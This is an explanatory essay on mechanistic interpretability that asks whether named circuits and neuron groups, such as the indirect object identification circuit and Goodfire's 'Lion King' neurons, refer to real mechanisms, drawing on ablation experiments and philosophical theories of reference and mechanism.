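# Do named circuits and neuron groups refer to real mechanisms inside a neural network?

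## What do researchers name when they name a circuit or a neuron group?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining and altering its internal parts. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the word "mechanistic" to causal mechanisms. In its narrowest sense, a mechanistic explanation must identify the internal steps that cause an output, so a correlation between an internal quantity and the input is not enough.

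Researchers name the parts they find in neural networks, such as "induction heads", "name mover heads", an "indirect object identification circuit" and, since October 2026, a "Lion King" group of neurons. These names suggest that each part does a particular job. Whether a name refers to a real mechanism in the one network for which it was coined depends partly on experiments and partly on what it takes for a scientific word to refer to anything.

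### The Lion King neurons

The Lion King group comes from Goodfire, an interpretability research company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that most single neurons in language models have one main job. One of the essay's demonstrations used Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the kingdom in Disney's *The Lion King*, the model answers "Scar", the villain. With 18 particular neurons removed, it answers "Simba", the hero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those 18 neurons and 0.91 with 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead.

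The random comparison rules out the explanation that disabling any 18 neurons at that depth makes the network lose the answer. Yavuz calls the demonstration a genuine causal experiment with an appropriate control. The public write-up does not report how Goodfire chose the number 18 or which operation "removed" the neurons. The group came from an attribution graph, a map of the computation on one prompt that shows which internal units contributed to the output and through which other units. *Circuit Tracing* describes a way to draw such graphs.

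Researchers could list the group as 18 pairs of numbers, each giving a neuron's layer and its position in that layer, but readers would learn nothing about a film from the list. The name "the Lion King neurons" conveys more. Readers will expect these neurons to be active on text about the film, to matter for other questions about it, and to matter much less for questions about the capital of France. They will probably also assume that the neurons carry information about the characters, which the model used to produce the answer "Scar".

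The experiment tests only a small part of that. The riddle is a two-hop question, so the model must find one thing (the hero, Simba) in order to find another (Scar). The altered model gave the halfway answer, "Simba". This could be because the 18 neurons carry out the second hop, but it could also be because the alteration just made the riddle harder. Yavuz found that three much smaller models, with nothing removed, typically make the same error when they fail two-hop questions.

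### The parts of a transformer

Qwen3-32B is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The components in each layer take the residual stream as input, compute something from it and add the result back in. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit gets a higher probability.

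Two kinds of component do the adding. The first, the attention head, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones by matching a "query" from the current position against a "key" from each candidate. It then brings over a transformed copy (the "value") of the information at the positions with high weights. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a high weight.

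The other kind is the MLP, or feed-forward layer, which handles each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons, and each outputs a single number, its activation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*), so it moves the stream along a single line, by an amount that varies from token to token.

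Because every component adds to the same stream, each one receives the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph with a connection, or edge, from every component to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. That total matches a count that treats each head's query, key and value as three separate inputs. A circuit is a subset of such a graph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. They can choose whole heads and MLPs as the nodes, or single neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues do in the circuit-tracing pipeline they built for *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

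### Taking a part out

Researchers "remove" a neuron by replacing its activation with another number and running the rest of the computation. The network's wiring stays the same, and the result depends on which number they choose.

In this invented example, a model is answering the Lion King riddle, and one of its neurons has an activation of 4. The margin is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba", so the model prefers "Scar" when the margin is positive. With everything else held fixed, the margin equals the neuron's activation minus 1.

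| Intervention | What goes in | Activation | Margin | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The neuron's own value | 4 | 3 | Scar |
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | −1 | Simba |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of other prompts | 3 | 2 | Scar |
| Resampling | Its value on an unrelated riddle | 2.5 | 1.5 | Scar |
| Patching | Its value on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" | 0.5 | −0.5 | Simba |

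The same neuron looks decisive under zero ablation and fairly unimportant under mean ablation. Zero ablation removes everything the neuron contributes, including any steady background level that later components depend on. Mean ablation keeps that background and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. Resampling is similar, but it substitutes a value that the neuron actually takes on some input. In patching, the experimenter chooses the source prompt, here because its answer is "Simba", and so can predict which way the output should move.

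Researchers can use these tools to test whether a part is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. To test necessity, they ablate the part, leave the rest alone, and see whether the behaviour disappears. To test sufficiency, they ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual terms for the patching versions. "Noising" tests necessity by putting a value from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, and "denoising" tests sufficiency by restoring a normal value in a corrupted run. A part can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a network contains two identical sub-circuits and either can produce the answer alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Goodfire's demonstration tests necessity on one riddle, so it does not show whether the 18 neurons would be sufficient.

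Faithfulness measures the degree to which a circuit is sufficient, meaning how closely it reproduces what the whole network does when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Hanna and colleagues compute it as (m − b′) / (b − b′), where b is the whole network's score on normal prompts, b′ is its score on corrupted ones, and m is the circuit's score. If the network scores 3.5 on normal prompts and 0.5 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 3.05 has a faithfulness of 0.85.

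### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known named circuit is a few years older and comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two was 3.56.

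The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced what one head sent directly to one destination with what it sent on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell a lot, that path mattered.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) stood out when the logits were the destination. On average, they gave 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this separately from the sentences that had suggested it. They calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the Name Mover Heads, and called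 two others, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, the Negative Name Mover Heads.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so these heads normally keep attention away from it, and the researchers named them S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). One step earlier in the circuit, they found heads that operate at the second "John". Some of these attend to the first "John", and the researchers called them Duplicate Token Heads. Others attend to the word just after the first "John" and depend on Previous Token Heads; these are Induction Heads, a type that earlier work had described. A set of backup heads, which take over when the name movers are ablated, brings the total to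 seven groups and 26 heads.

Read as an algorithm, the circuit finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs what is left. The evidence that the heads do their assigned jobs is uneven. The copying test on the name movers is strong, since it uses the heads' own weights and could easily have failed. Patching also gives good evidence of what the duplicate token and induction heads pass to the S-inhibition heads. Patching in the output of these early heads from sentences with altered name positions cut the logit difference nearly as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves (at least 88% of that drop). Patching in output from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So the early heads seem to pass on the repeated name's position and very little about which name it is. But Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the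 duplicate token heads for lack of time, and they left the MLPs running throughout, although the model cannot do the task at all when every MLP after the first layer is ablated.

The full circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. A smaller version without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1, so faithfulness is no reason to prefer the larger circuit. The larger circuit did track the model better when the researchers removed further heads from both and compared what remained. But a worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of 3.09 between the two, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their circuit fails the hardest tests.

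The researchers also ran a test that bears directly on the heads' jobs. If the model works by discarding repeated names, then repeating Mary as well should make it choose John more often. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This was a real prediction and it was correct, but the researchers conceded that a clever person could have thought of the example without knowing about any circuit, and that they did not fully understand what the heads were doing in it.

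Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare with.

### Circuits that a program finds

Wang and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed that such studies follow a common routine. A researcher picks a behaviour, along with a dataset and a metric for it, decides how finely to divide the network, and then patches repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour does not need. Their program, ACDC, automates the last step.

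ACDC starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the value an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the intact network. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

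Testing edges one by one is slow, so much of the later work estimates their effects instead. The basic estimate for an edge is (z′ − z) · g, where z and z′ are the sending component's outputs on the normal and the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the receiving component's input changes. One backward pass through the network gives g for every edge. But g only describes how the loss behaves very close to the normal prompt. The loss can be flat there and steep a little further away, in which case an important edge gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the straight line between the corrupted and the normal input. A greedy search then picks a set number of edges by score. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges and at least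 85% of the model's performance.

The circuit that ACDC finds depends on its settings. A higher threshold usually gives a smaller circuit, and in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, the order in which the program visited the components changed the result. They also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered them perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from corrupted prompts.

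Some researchers accept this dependence and build it into their definition of "circuit". Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour is faithful to the whole model's on a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues call "circuit" an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they say they intend the definition to depend on the method. They point out that people still speak of "the IOI circuit" as if there were exactly one. Under an operational definition, any subgraph that passes the chosen test is a circuit, so there is no further question of whether it really is one.

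### A list and a job

ACDC and EAP-IG return edges, without labels such as "name mover". Conmy and colleagues treat interpreting the components as separate work that comes after the search. A name like "the IOI circuit" can therefore refer either to a set of edges or to an interpretation of what the components do, and people switch between the two without noticing.

A name can be shorthand for a list of parts, such as 26 heads, 68 edges, or particular neurons in particular layers. A name used this way is hard to get wrong because it only identifies the parts, and a label like "group 7" would work as well. Anyone with the model can look up the parts, ablate them and see what changes.

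A name can also say what the parts do. We call a name that implies a job a mechanism term, and we call the job its role description. "Name mover heads" is a mechanism term, and its role description is roughly "copies the name it attends to into the output". A role description can be false even when the list of parts is accurate and the ablation has the effect the researchers reported.

The name "induction head" picks out the right heads in the IOI circuit but describes a job they do elsewhere. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they help the model predict B after the next A. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's two main induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, and both behaved this way. The IOI circuit, however, uses these heads to signal that "John" has already appeared, and where, rather than to predict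 the word that followed the first "John".

The name "the Lion King neurons" can lead to the same mistake. Removing the 18 listed neurons changes the model's answer to this riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", but this result is only about the neurons on that list. If they are also Lion King neurons in the fuller sense, removing them should disrupt answers to other questions about the film, including those whose correct answer is Simba, and should have much less effect on a two-hop riddle about another story.

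## What does it take for a scientific term to refer to something real?

The 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B exist whether or not anyone calls them "the Lion King neurons". It is less clear how closely their function must match the one the name implies before the name refers to a real mechanism. Philosophers of science have studied this problem using older terms, such as "electron", "gene" and "phlogiston". Scientists coined these terms for things they could not see and often described them wrongly at first, yet some of the terms, though not all, turned out to refer to something real.

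A theory of reference explains what connects a word to a thing and when that connection fails. Of the two main theories, one bases the connection on description and the other on causal contact. Many later accounts of scientific terms combine the two.

### Reference by description

According to the descriptive theory, a term refers to whatever uniquely fits the description that scientists attach to it. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, turned this into a procedure. He writes a new theory as one long sentence, replaces each of its new terms with a variable, and asks what in the world makes the result true. If exactly one set of things does, the terms name those things; otherwise they name nothing. Lewis's example of a term that names nothing is "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from burning materials. He concludes that terms also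 name nothing when several sets of things make the sentence true, since any choice between the sets would be arbitrary.

*Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) writes the definition of a single term F as F = the x such that T(x), where T(x) lists what the defining assumptions require of x. For "atom", T(x) might require that x is among the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind of x, and that the kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. The definition does not guarantee that atoms exist. Chemists needed experiments to establish that something meets all three requirements.

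The standard objection is that a small error in a term's definition can leave the term referring to nothing. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* gives the example of early physicists who firmly believed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics later showed to be false. If that belief was part of the definition of "electron", then nothing fits the definition, and the physicists who first detected electrons were never talking about them. Taking beliefs out of the definition avoids this problem, but several different things may then fit what is left.

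Lewis suggested that a term could name whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, if it comes near enough, but did not say how near that is. Papineau sorts the assumptions about F into those that certainly belong to its definition, those that certainly do not, and those whose status is unclear. If the assumptions that certainly belong pick out a single thing, and that thing also meets the unclear ones, then F refers to it whether or not the unclear ones are part of the definition. A vague definition is therefore usually harmless, and causes trouble only when including or excluding the unclear assumptions changes what fits.

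### Reference by causal contact

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a different theory, in which a name gets its reference from contact with the thing itself. Someone points at a sample and says "Let's call this sort of yellow metal gold". The word then refers to whatever kind of stuff is in the sample, even if part of the description, such as the colour, is wrong. Other people pick up the word from the first speaker and so refer to the same stuff, however little they know about it.

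Nobody can point at an electron, so we have to name unobservable things by saying "Let's call whatever causes these effects x". One objection is that this makes reference too easy, because something always causes the effects. If "phlogiston" means whatever causes combustion, it refers to oxygen, and "phlogiston exists" is trivially true. Hao thinks this objection misreads Putnam, who also required the causal description to be at least approximately true. Putnam gave Niels Bohr's "electron" the benefit of the doubt, since Bohr would have accepted reasonable corrections to his description (and later did), but denied it to "phlogiston". Hao objects instead that Putnam never explained what separates a reasonable correction from an unreasonable one.

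Pointing is also ambiguous. A sample of water is both a sample of liquid and a sample of a hydrogen compound, so the speaker must indicate which kind the word is for. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Weber, in *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds*, argues that it is especially hard to avoid with things that people classify by function. Someone who points at their chest and says "that thumping thing in there, and everything else with the same function" has not defined "heart", because the organ makes noise and produces heat and carbon dioxide as well as pumping blood. The speaker has to specify that pumping blood is the function they mean.

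Mechanism terms are in the same position. A researcher can identify an attention head exactly by its layer and number, but the head has many effects. Only a description of the head's role settles which effect the name refers to.

### Combining the two

In 1999, Stathis Psillos proposed an account of reference that combines description with causal contact. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, reconstructs the account as three conditions. First, scientists use the term to pick out a causal origin of some observed phenomena (the causal link). Second, that origin fits the theory's core description of how it produces those phenomena (satisfaction). Third, the core description captures properties that define the origin's kind and that the theory needs to explain the phenomena (tracking). The causal link supplies a set of candidates, and the other two conditions narrow them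 down, ideally to one.

This account handles phlogiston well. Oxygen is one of the causes of combustion, so it meets the first condition. But phlogiston was supposed to be inside the fuel and to leave it during burning, whereas oxygen comes from the air. Oxygen therefore fails the second condition, as does everything else.

Rivat objects that the account still makes reference too easy in some cases and too hard in others. Psillos held that "luminiferous ether", James Clerk Maxwell's supposed medium for light, referred to the electromagnetic field, because both carry light waves and store their energy. Rivat replies that Maxwell's ether was mechanical and made of molecules, and that a description omitting those properties is so general that very different things would fit it. For "gravity", the account makes reference too hard. Newton's gravitational force acts at a distance, whereas in general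 relativity, gravitational effects spread locally through curved space-time. These core descriptions contradict each other, yet physicists seem justified in talking about a relation between massive bodies near the Earth.

Both problems arise because one phenomenon can have several causes nested inside one another. Galileo used "heaviness" for whatever makes bodies fall. The word could refer to a property of the falling body, a force between the body and the Earth, the curvature of space-time, or a collection of gravitons (hypothetical particles of gravity). Each is a plausible cause at a different scale, and Psillos's conditions do not determine which one the word refers to.

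### Rivat's range condition

Rivat's solution is to identify the domain where a theory's predictions are accurate, and to allow its terms to refer only to things that belong to that domain. Galileo's law treats the acceleration of a falling body as constant, which is accurate only for drops close to the ground. Within that range, one can describe the fall without including the Earth, so "heaviness" could refer to a large-scale property of the body but not to a force between the body and the Earth.

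The revised account again has three conditions. A term in a theory refers to x when:

- **Causal link:** scientists introduce or use the term to pick out x as a causal origin of certain phenomena, within the domain set by the range over which the theory is empirically accurate.
- **Satisfaction:** x fits the core causal-explanatory description of those phenomena that the theory associates with the term.
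- **Tracking:** the core description applies to that same limited range, so claims about anything beyond it play no part in fixing the reference.

In some parts of physics, the equations themselves help to locate the range. Physicists call a theory "effective" when they write its limits into it. Rivat's example is Newton's law for a body of mass m falling towards the Earth:

m · d²r/dt² = −(GMm/r²) · (1 + b₁(r₀/r) + b₂(r₀/r)² + …)

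Here r is the distance from the Earth's centre, M is the Earth's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The law breaks down at some short distance r₀, and the terms with the unknown numbers b₁, b₂ and so on stand for whatever physics the original law leaves out. If b₁ is about 1 and r is a million times r₀, the first correction changes the force by one part in a million. Physicists can therefore rely on the law at large distances without knowing what happens near r₀. This is also why a description of gravity that applies only at large distances will probably still hold under the next theory.

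Ernest Rutherford had no such formula and had to rely on the conditions under which his model had worked. In the early 1910s, he, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils and found that a significant number were deflected at large angles. Electrons are too light to turn such particles around. Rutherford concluded that each atom has a nucleus, a compact positive charge at its centre. The energy of the incoming particles gave a minimum for the mass of the nucleus and a maximum for its radius, since a particle with more energy gets closer before the repulsion stops it.

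"Atomic nucleus" meets all three conditions. Rutherford used the term for the cause of the large-angle scattering, and his experiments narrowed the candidates to dense objects inside atoms, at the level of detail that his particles could resolve. Something at that level fits the core description of a very small, massive, positive charge that deflects other positive charges. The description covers only what the experiments could test. Physicists could picture the nucleus as a point with no size, but no experiment had tested that, so it doesn't help determine what the term refers to. The discovery that nuclei have a size and an internal structure therefore did not show that Rutherford's term had failed to refer.

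The range also determines which of the nested candidates the term refers to. A nucleus is a collection of protons and neutrons, and that collection also fits Rutherford's description. But his particles could not resolve individual neutrons, so in Rivat's view "atomic nucleus" in Rutherford's model did not refer to them.

### Phlogiston and dephlogisticated air

The phlogiston chemists had good evidence that burning materials exchange something with their surroundings. Rivat thinks a term such as "principle of combustion" could have referred to it successfully, provided the chemists left open whether the fuel gives it off or takes it in. But the core description of "phlogiston" included release from the fuel, which was more detail than their experiments could support. Metals gain weight when they burn to powder. Chemists commonly explained this by saying that phlogiston is lighter than air,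 which they could not test independently. Supporters of the oxygen theory later burned sulphur and phosphorus in closed vessels with limited amounts of air and water. Together with the assumption that reactions conserve weight, experiments like these were strong evidence that burning metals take something in.

A theory can succeed for reasons other than luck even if one of its terms fails to refer. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, argues that when a new theory replaces a successful one, the expressions responsible for the old theory's success correspond to expressions in the new one, at least where both succeed. Schurz's example of phlogiston and oxygen fits with Rivat's remark about the "principle of combustion". Part of what the phlogiston chemists said was about something real, even though the word "phlogiston" didn't refer to anything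 real.

Hao objects that Rivat's range condition cannot handle a term that refers successfully even though its theory is wrong everywhere. In 1774, Joseph Priestley heated mercuric oxide and collected a gas that supported breathing and burning much better than ordinary air. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more of it. His theory isn't accurate in any range, but the gas was oxygen, and Hao thinks Priestley referred to it.

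Hao therefore replaces Rivat's estimate of the range with a description of how to do the experiment. The reference-fixing description then combines the causal properties scientists attribute to the thing with the apparatus and conditions under which it shows them. Priestley's gas did keep a candle burning brightly, and anyone who follows his procedure today will get the same gas. "Phlogiston" still fails to refer, because no experimental set-up shows burning fuel releasing the substance that causes the burning. On this view, a name can contain a false theory and still refer, as long as the properties its users rely on to identify the thing are real.

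### Terms that refer to several things in part

Sometimes a term fits two things about equally well, and no amount of information about its users settles which one it refers to. Hartry Field proposed in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that such a term partially refers to each. His main example was "mass" in Newtonian physics. Relativity distinguishes proper mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Physicists before Einstein did not have this distinction, so nothing determined which of the two they meant.

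Weber explains that one can still work out which of their statements were true by testing each one on both candidates. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true of relativistic mass and false of proper mass, so its truth value is indeterminate. For a given observer, "The Earth has less mass than the Sun" is true of both, so Field counts it as true. The philosopher Christina McLeish proposes a looser rule, in which a statement is true if at least one candidate makes it true, and she adds "nothing at all" as a candidate. People can then say truly that dephlogisticated air supports breathing and, in another sense, that it doesn't exist. Weber warns that the looser rule could make the notion of reference empty unless it also explains how a term can fail to refer.

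Weber prefers another solution for biology. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues introduced "gene" to explain inheritance in fruit flies. The genes they studied sat on chromosomes and followed Gregor Mendel's laws, but bacterial genes do not follow those laws. If Morgan's word covered all the genes that biologists recognise today, most of his general claims were false. Weber suggests that the word referred fully to a narrower kind, the genes of fruit flies and perhaps of sufficiently similar organisms, for which the claims hold.

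### Applying the conditions to a circuit name

Rivat writes about physics, and the application to neural networks that follows is this text's own. The behaviour takes the place of the observed phenomenon, the listed parts are the candidate referent, the role description is the core description, and the tested conditions are the range. For the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the comparison with Rutherford's term looks like this:

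| | "Atomic nucleus" | "Name mover heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Particles scatter at large angles | The model prefers the indirect object's name to the subject's |
| Candidate referent | Dense objects inside atoms | Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 |
| Core description | A very small, massive, positive charge that deflects particles | Heads that copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Range | The metals and particle energies in the experiments | Sentences from 15 templates, path patching, the logit difference, whole heads |

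Path patching is the evidence for the causal link, and the copying test is the evidence for satisfaction. The tracking condition limits what people commit to when they use the name. The assumption that these heads copy names in every kind of text resembles the picture of the nucleus as a point, because the experiments did not test it. If the assumption is false, the name still refers within its range. But nobody is justified in making it, and Rivat advises assuming that a term fails in untested domains until evidence shows otherwise. The range also determines the level of detail. The researchers ablated and tested whole heads, so "name mover" refers to heads, not to smaller parts inside them.

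The causal link is much easier to establish in a network than in an atom. Rutherford had to infer that the atom had anything at its centre, whereas a researcher can look up head 9.9 and change it. Most of the difficulty is therefore in meeting the satisfaction condition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides interpretability research similarly, into finding the parts responsible for a behaviour and explaining what they do. The explanation supplies the description that the parts found in the first phase have to satisfy.

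The range is harder to establish for a circuit than in physics. No equation for GPT-2 small has a term like r₀/r that shows where a claim about name movers will fail, so researchers can find the limits only by testing. Rivat expects sciences that are less mathematical to need a looser notion of range, and describes the range of phlogiston partly as a list of substances and reactions. A circuit's range would be a list of prompt types, replacement values and output measures rather than an interval on a scale. Hao's version suits this case well because researchers know exactly what procedure they used, even when they do not know how far the result extends.

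Weber's discussion of genes adds a reason to keep the reference narrow. A stretch of DNA is a gene only in a cell with the machinery to use it. Similarly, a name mover head helps produce the right name only because other heads direct its attention. Its role depends on its surroundings, which may differ in another kind of text.

Some circuit names may partially refer to more than one circuit. Someone who says "the IOI circuit" may not specifically mean either the full 26-head version or the smaller version without the negative and backup heads. By Field's rule, "the IOI circuit contains name mover heads" is true because it holds for both versions, while "the IOI circuit contains backup heads" is indeterminate because it holds only for the full version. If many circuits pass the same tests, we could also let the name refer to the whole class of them.

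Bishop and Stich (1998) criticise making issues in the philosophy of science depend on questions of reference. The criticism partly applies here, because deciding that a loosely fitting name refers after all changes nothing in the network. The conditions for reference are still useful because they distinguish three mistakes a researcher might make: picking parts that do not affect the behaviour, misdescribing what the right parts do, and applying a correct description too broadly.

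### A name that fails and a name that is partly wrong

Yavuz ran two experiments that illustrate the difference between failure and partial misdescription. The names used for the neurons here are invented.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect under zero ablation. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong letters by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons on ten new questions reduced the margin by 24%. A researcher might call them "the capital neurons" and say they carry the information about which city is correct.

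Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they take on other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The activations typically had a size of about 2.5 and differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Neurons that behave almost identically for France and Sweden are very unlikely to carry information about which city to choose. They supply a steady signal that the answer depends on, and zero ablation removes it.

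"The capital neurons" therefore fails to refer for the same reason that "phlogiston" did. The causal link is real, but the neurons do not do the job that the name implies. Other parts of the network may well carry the information about the city, but the name was given to these 12 neurons, so it does not refer to those parts. A more modest name, such as "the steady-signal neurons", would refer, just as "principle of combustion" would have. The experiment does not show whether the signal is specific to questions about capitals, since all the replacement values came from such questions.

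The second experiment used two-hop questions like the Lion King riddle in three other small models. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their values from the first hop alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". In 26 of 32 cases, the model began its reply with the halfway answer, such as "Simba". Patching 12 random neurons never changed which answer the model ranked higher. The chosen patches typically raised the logit of the halfway answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7. The name could be "the halfway neurons", and the role description could be that they carry the halfway answer and do nothing else that affects the outcome.

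The second half of that description is wrong. Yavuz also patched the neurons with values from a two-hop question unrelated to Simba. Depending on the model, this typically removed 85 to 92% of the margin in favour of the correct answer, though the estimates are very uncertain. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the computation, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the halfway answer. The first half is also in some doubt, because these models tend to give the halfway answer when they make mistakes without any patching. Patching in the first hop of an unrelated question would be a sharper test. If values from a question about the Eiffel Tower made the model answer "France" to the Lion King riddle, disturbance alone could not explain that answer.

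On the present evidence, "the halfway neurons" probably refers to something real but partly misdescribes it. In Papineau's terms, the claim that the neurons carry the halfway answer certainly belongs to the definition. Researchers could drop the claim that they do nothing else and still be talking about the same neurons, just as physicists dropped the claim that electrons have definite positions and were still talking about electrons. They could not drop any claim from "the capital neurons" in this way, because the only role proposed for those neurons was to carry information about the city.

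## What would count as a mechanism inside a trained network?

The 12 "capital neurons" affected the model's answers but did not do the job their name implied. Philosophers of biology and neuroscience have tried to say in general what it takes for a set of parts to do a job. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. In a heart, the entities are chambers and valves, and the activities are contracting, opening and closing. The organisation is the layout and timing that push blood in one direction. A dissected heart still has its chambers and valves, but it is no longer a mechanism for pumping.

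In the indirect object identification circuit, the entities are attention heads, and their activities include copying a name and steering attention away from one. The organisation is the order of the layers and which heads read the output of which others. The process starts with a sentence and ends with logits. A list of the circuit's 26 heads therefore gives only the entities. A graph of edges adds some of the organisation, and a description of each head's role gives the activities.

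### Which parts belong to the mechanism

All 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small run on every sentence, so being active during a task does not make a head part of the mechanism for that task. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises a test that Carl Craver proposed in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). The component must be a part of the whole, and the two must be mutually manipulable, meaning that an ideal intervention on either one changes what the other does. For example, damage to the hippocampus makes an animal worse at finding its way through a maze, and putting the animal in a maze makes its hippocampus more active.

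Ablation is only the first half of this test. The capital neurons pass that half, but they fail the second if the phenomenon is choosing the correct city, because their activations barely change from one city to another. The name mover heads respond clearly to changes in the sentence, but ablating them makes them look less important than they are, because backup heads take over.

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argue that the second half of Craver's test requires something impossible. Craver took the idea of an ideal intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, to test whether A causes B, an experimenter must change A without also changing B by a route that bypasses A. But a whole consists of its parts. Nobody can make a heart pump faster without changing some of its chambers or valves, and the faster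 pumping does not come first and then cause the chambers to contract faster. Any intervention on the whole is therefore "fat-handed", meaning that it also changes some of the parts directly.

Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that Craver's account implies either that no part ever belongs to a mechanism or that belonging to a mechanism is just a kind of causing. They show how to adapt Woodward's theory to avoid both unwelcome results, but on the adapted theory no experiment can directly support a claim that a part belongs to a mechanism. They suggest using fat-handedness as indirect evidence instead. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) by replacing the old test with one based on matched pairs of experiments. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), Baumgartner and Casini call the criticism of the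 original test decisive and note that its replacement is increasingly accepted in several fields.

Interpretability researchers can mostly avoid this problem, because they don't need to intervene on the whole. They can change the prompt, which is not part of the network, and see how a head's output changes. They can then change the head's output and see how the logits change. Both are ordinary causal experiments, and together they can show that the head lies on a causal route from the prompt to the answer. Craver and his co-authors now base their account on this kind of "causal betweenness". This is a modest finding, because it doesn't show what the head contributes along that route.

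### Hacking's argument from manipulation

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that scientists learn what is real much more by using things than by testing theories about them. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes physicists who were searching for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. To adjust the charge on a tiny ball of niobium, they sprayed it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded, "if you can spray them then they are real". The physicists relied on electrons' behavior to investigate something else, rather than testing whether electrons exist, and the equipment worked.

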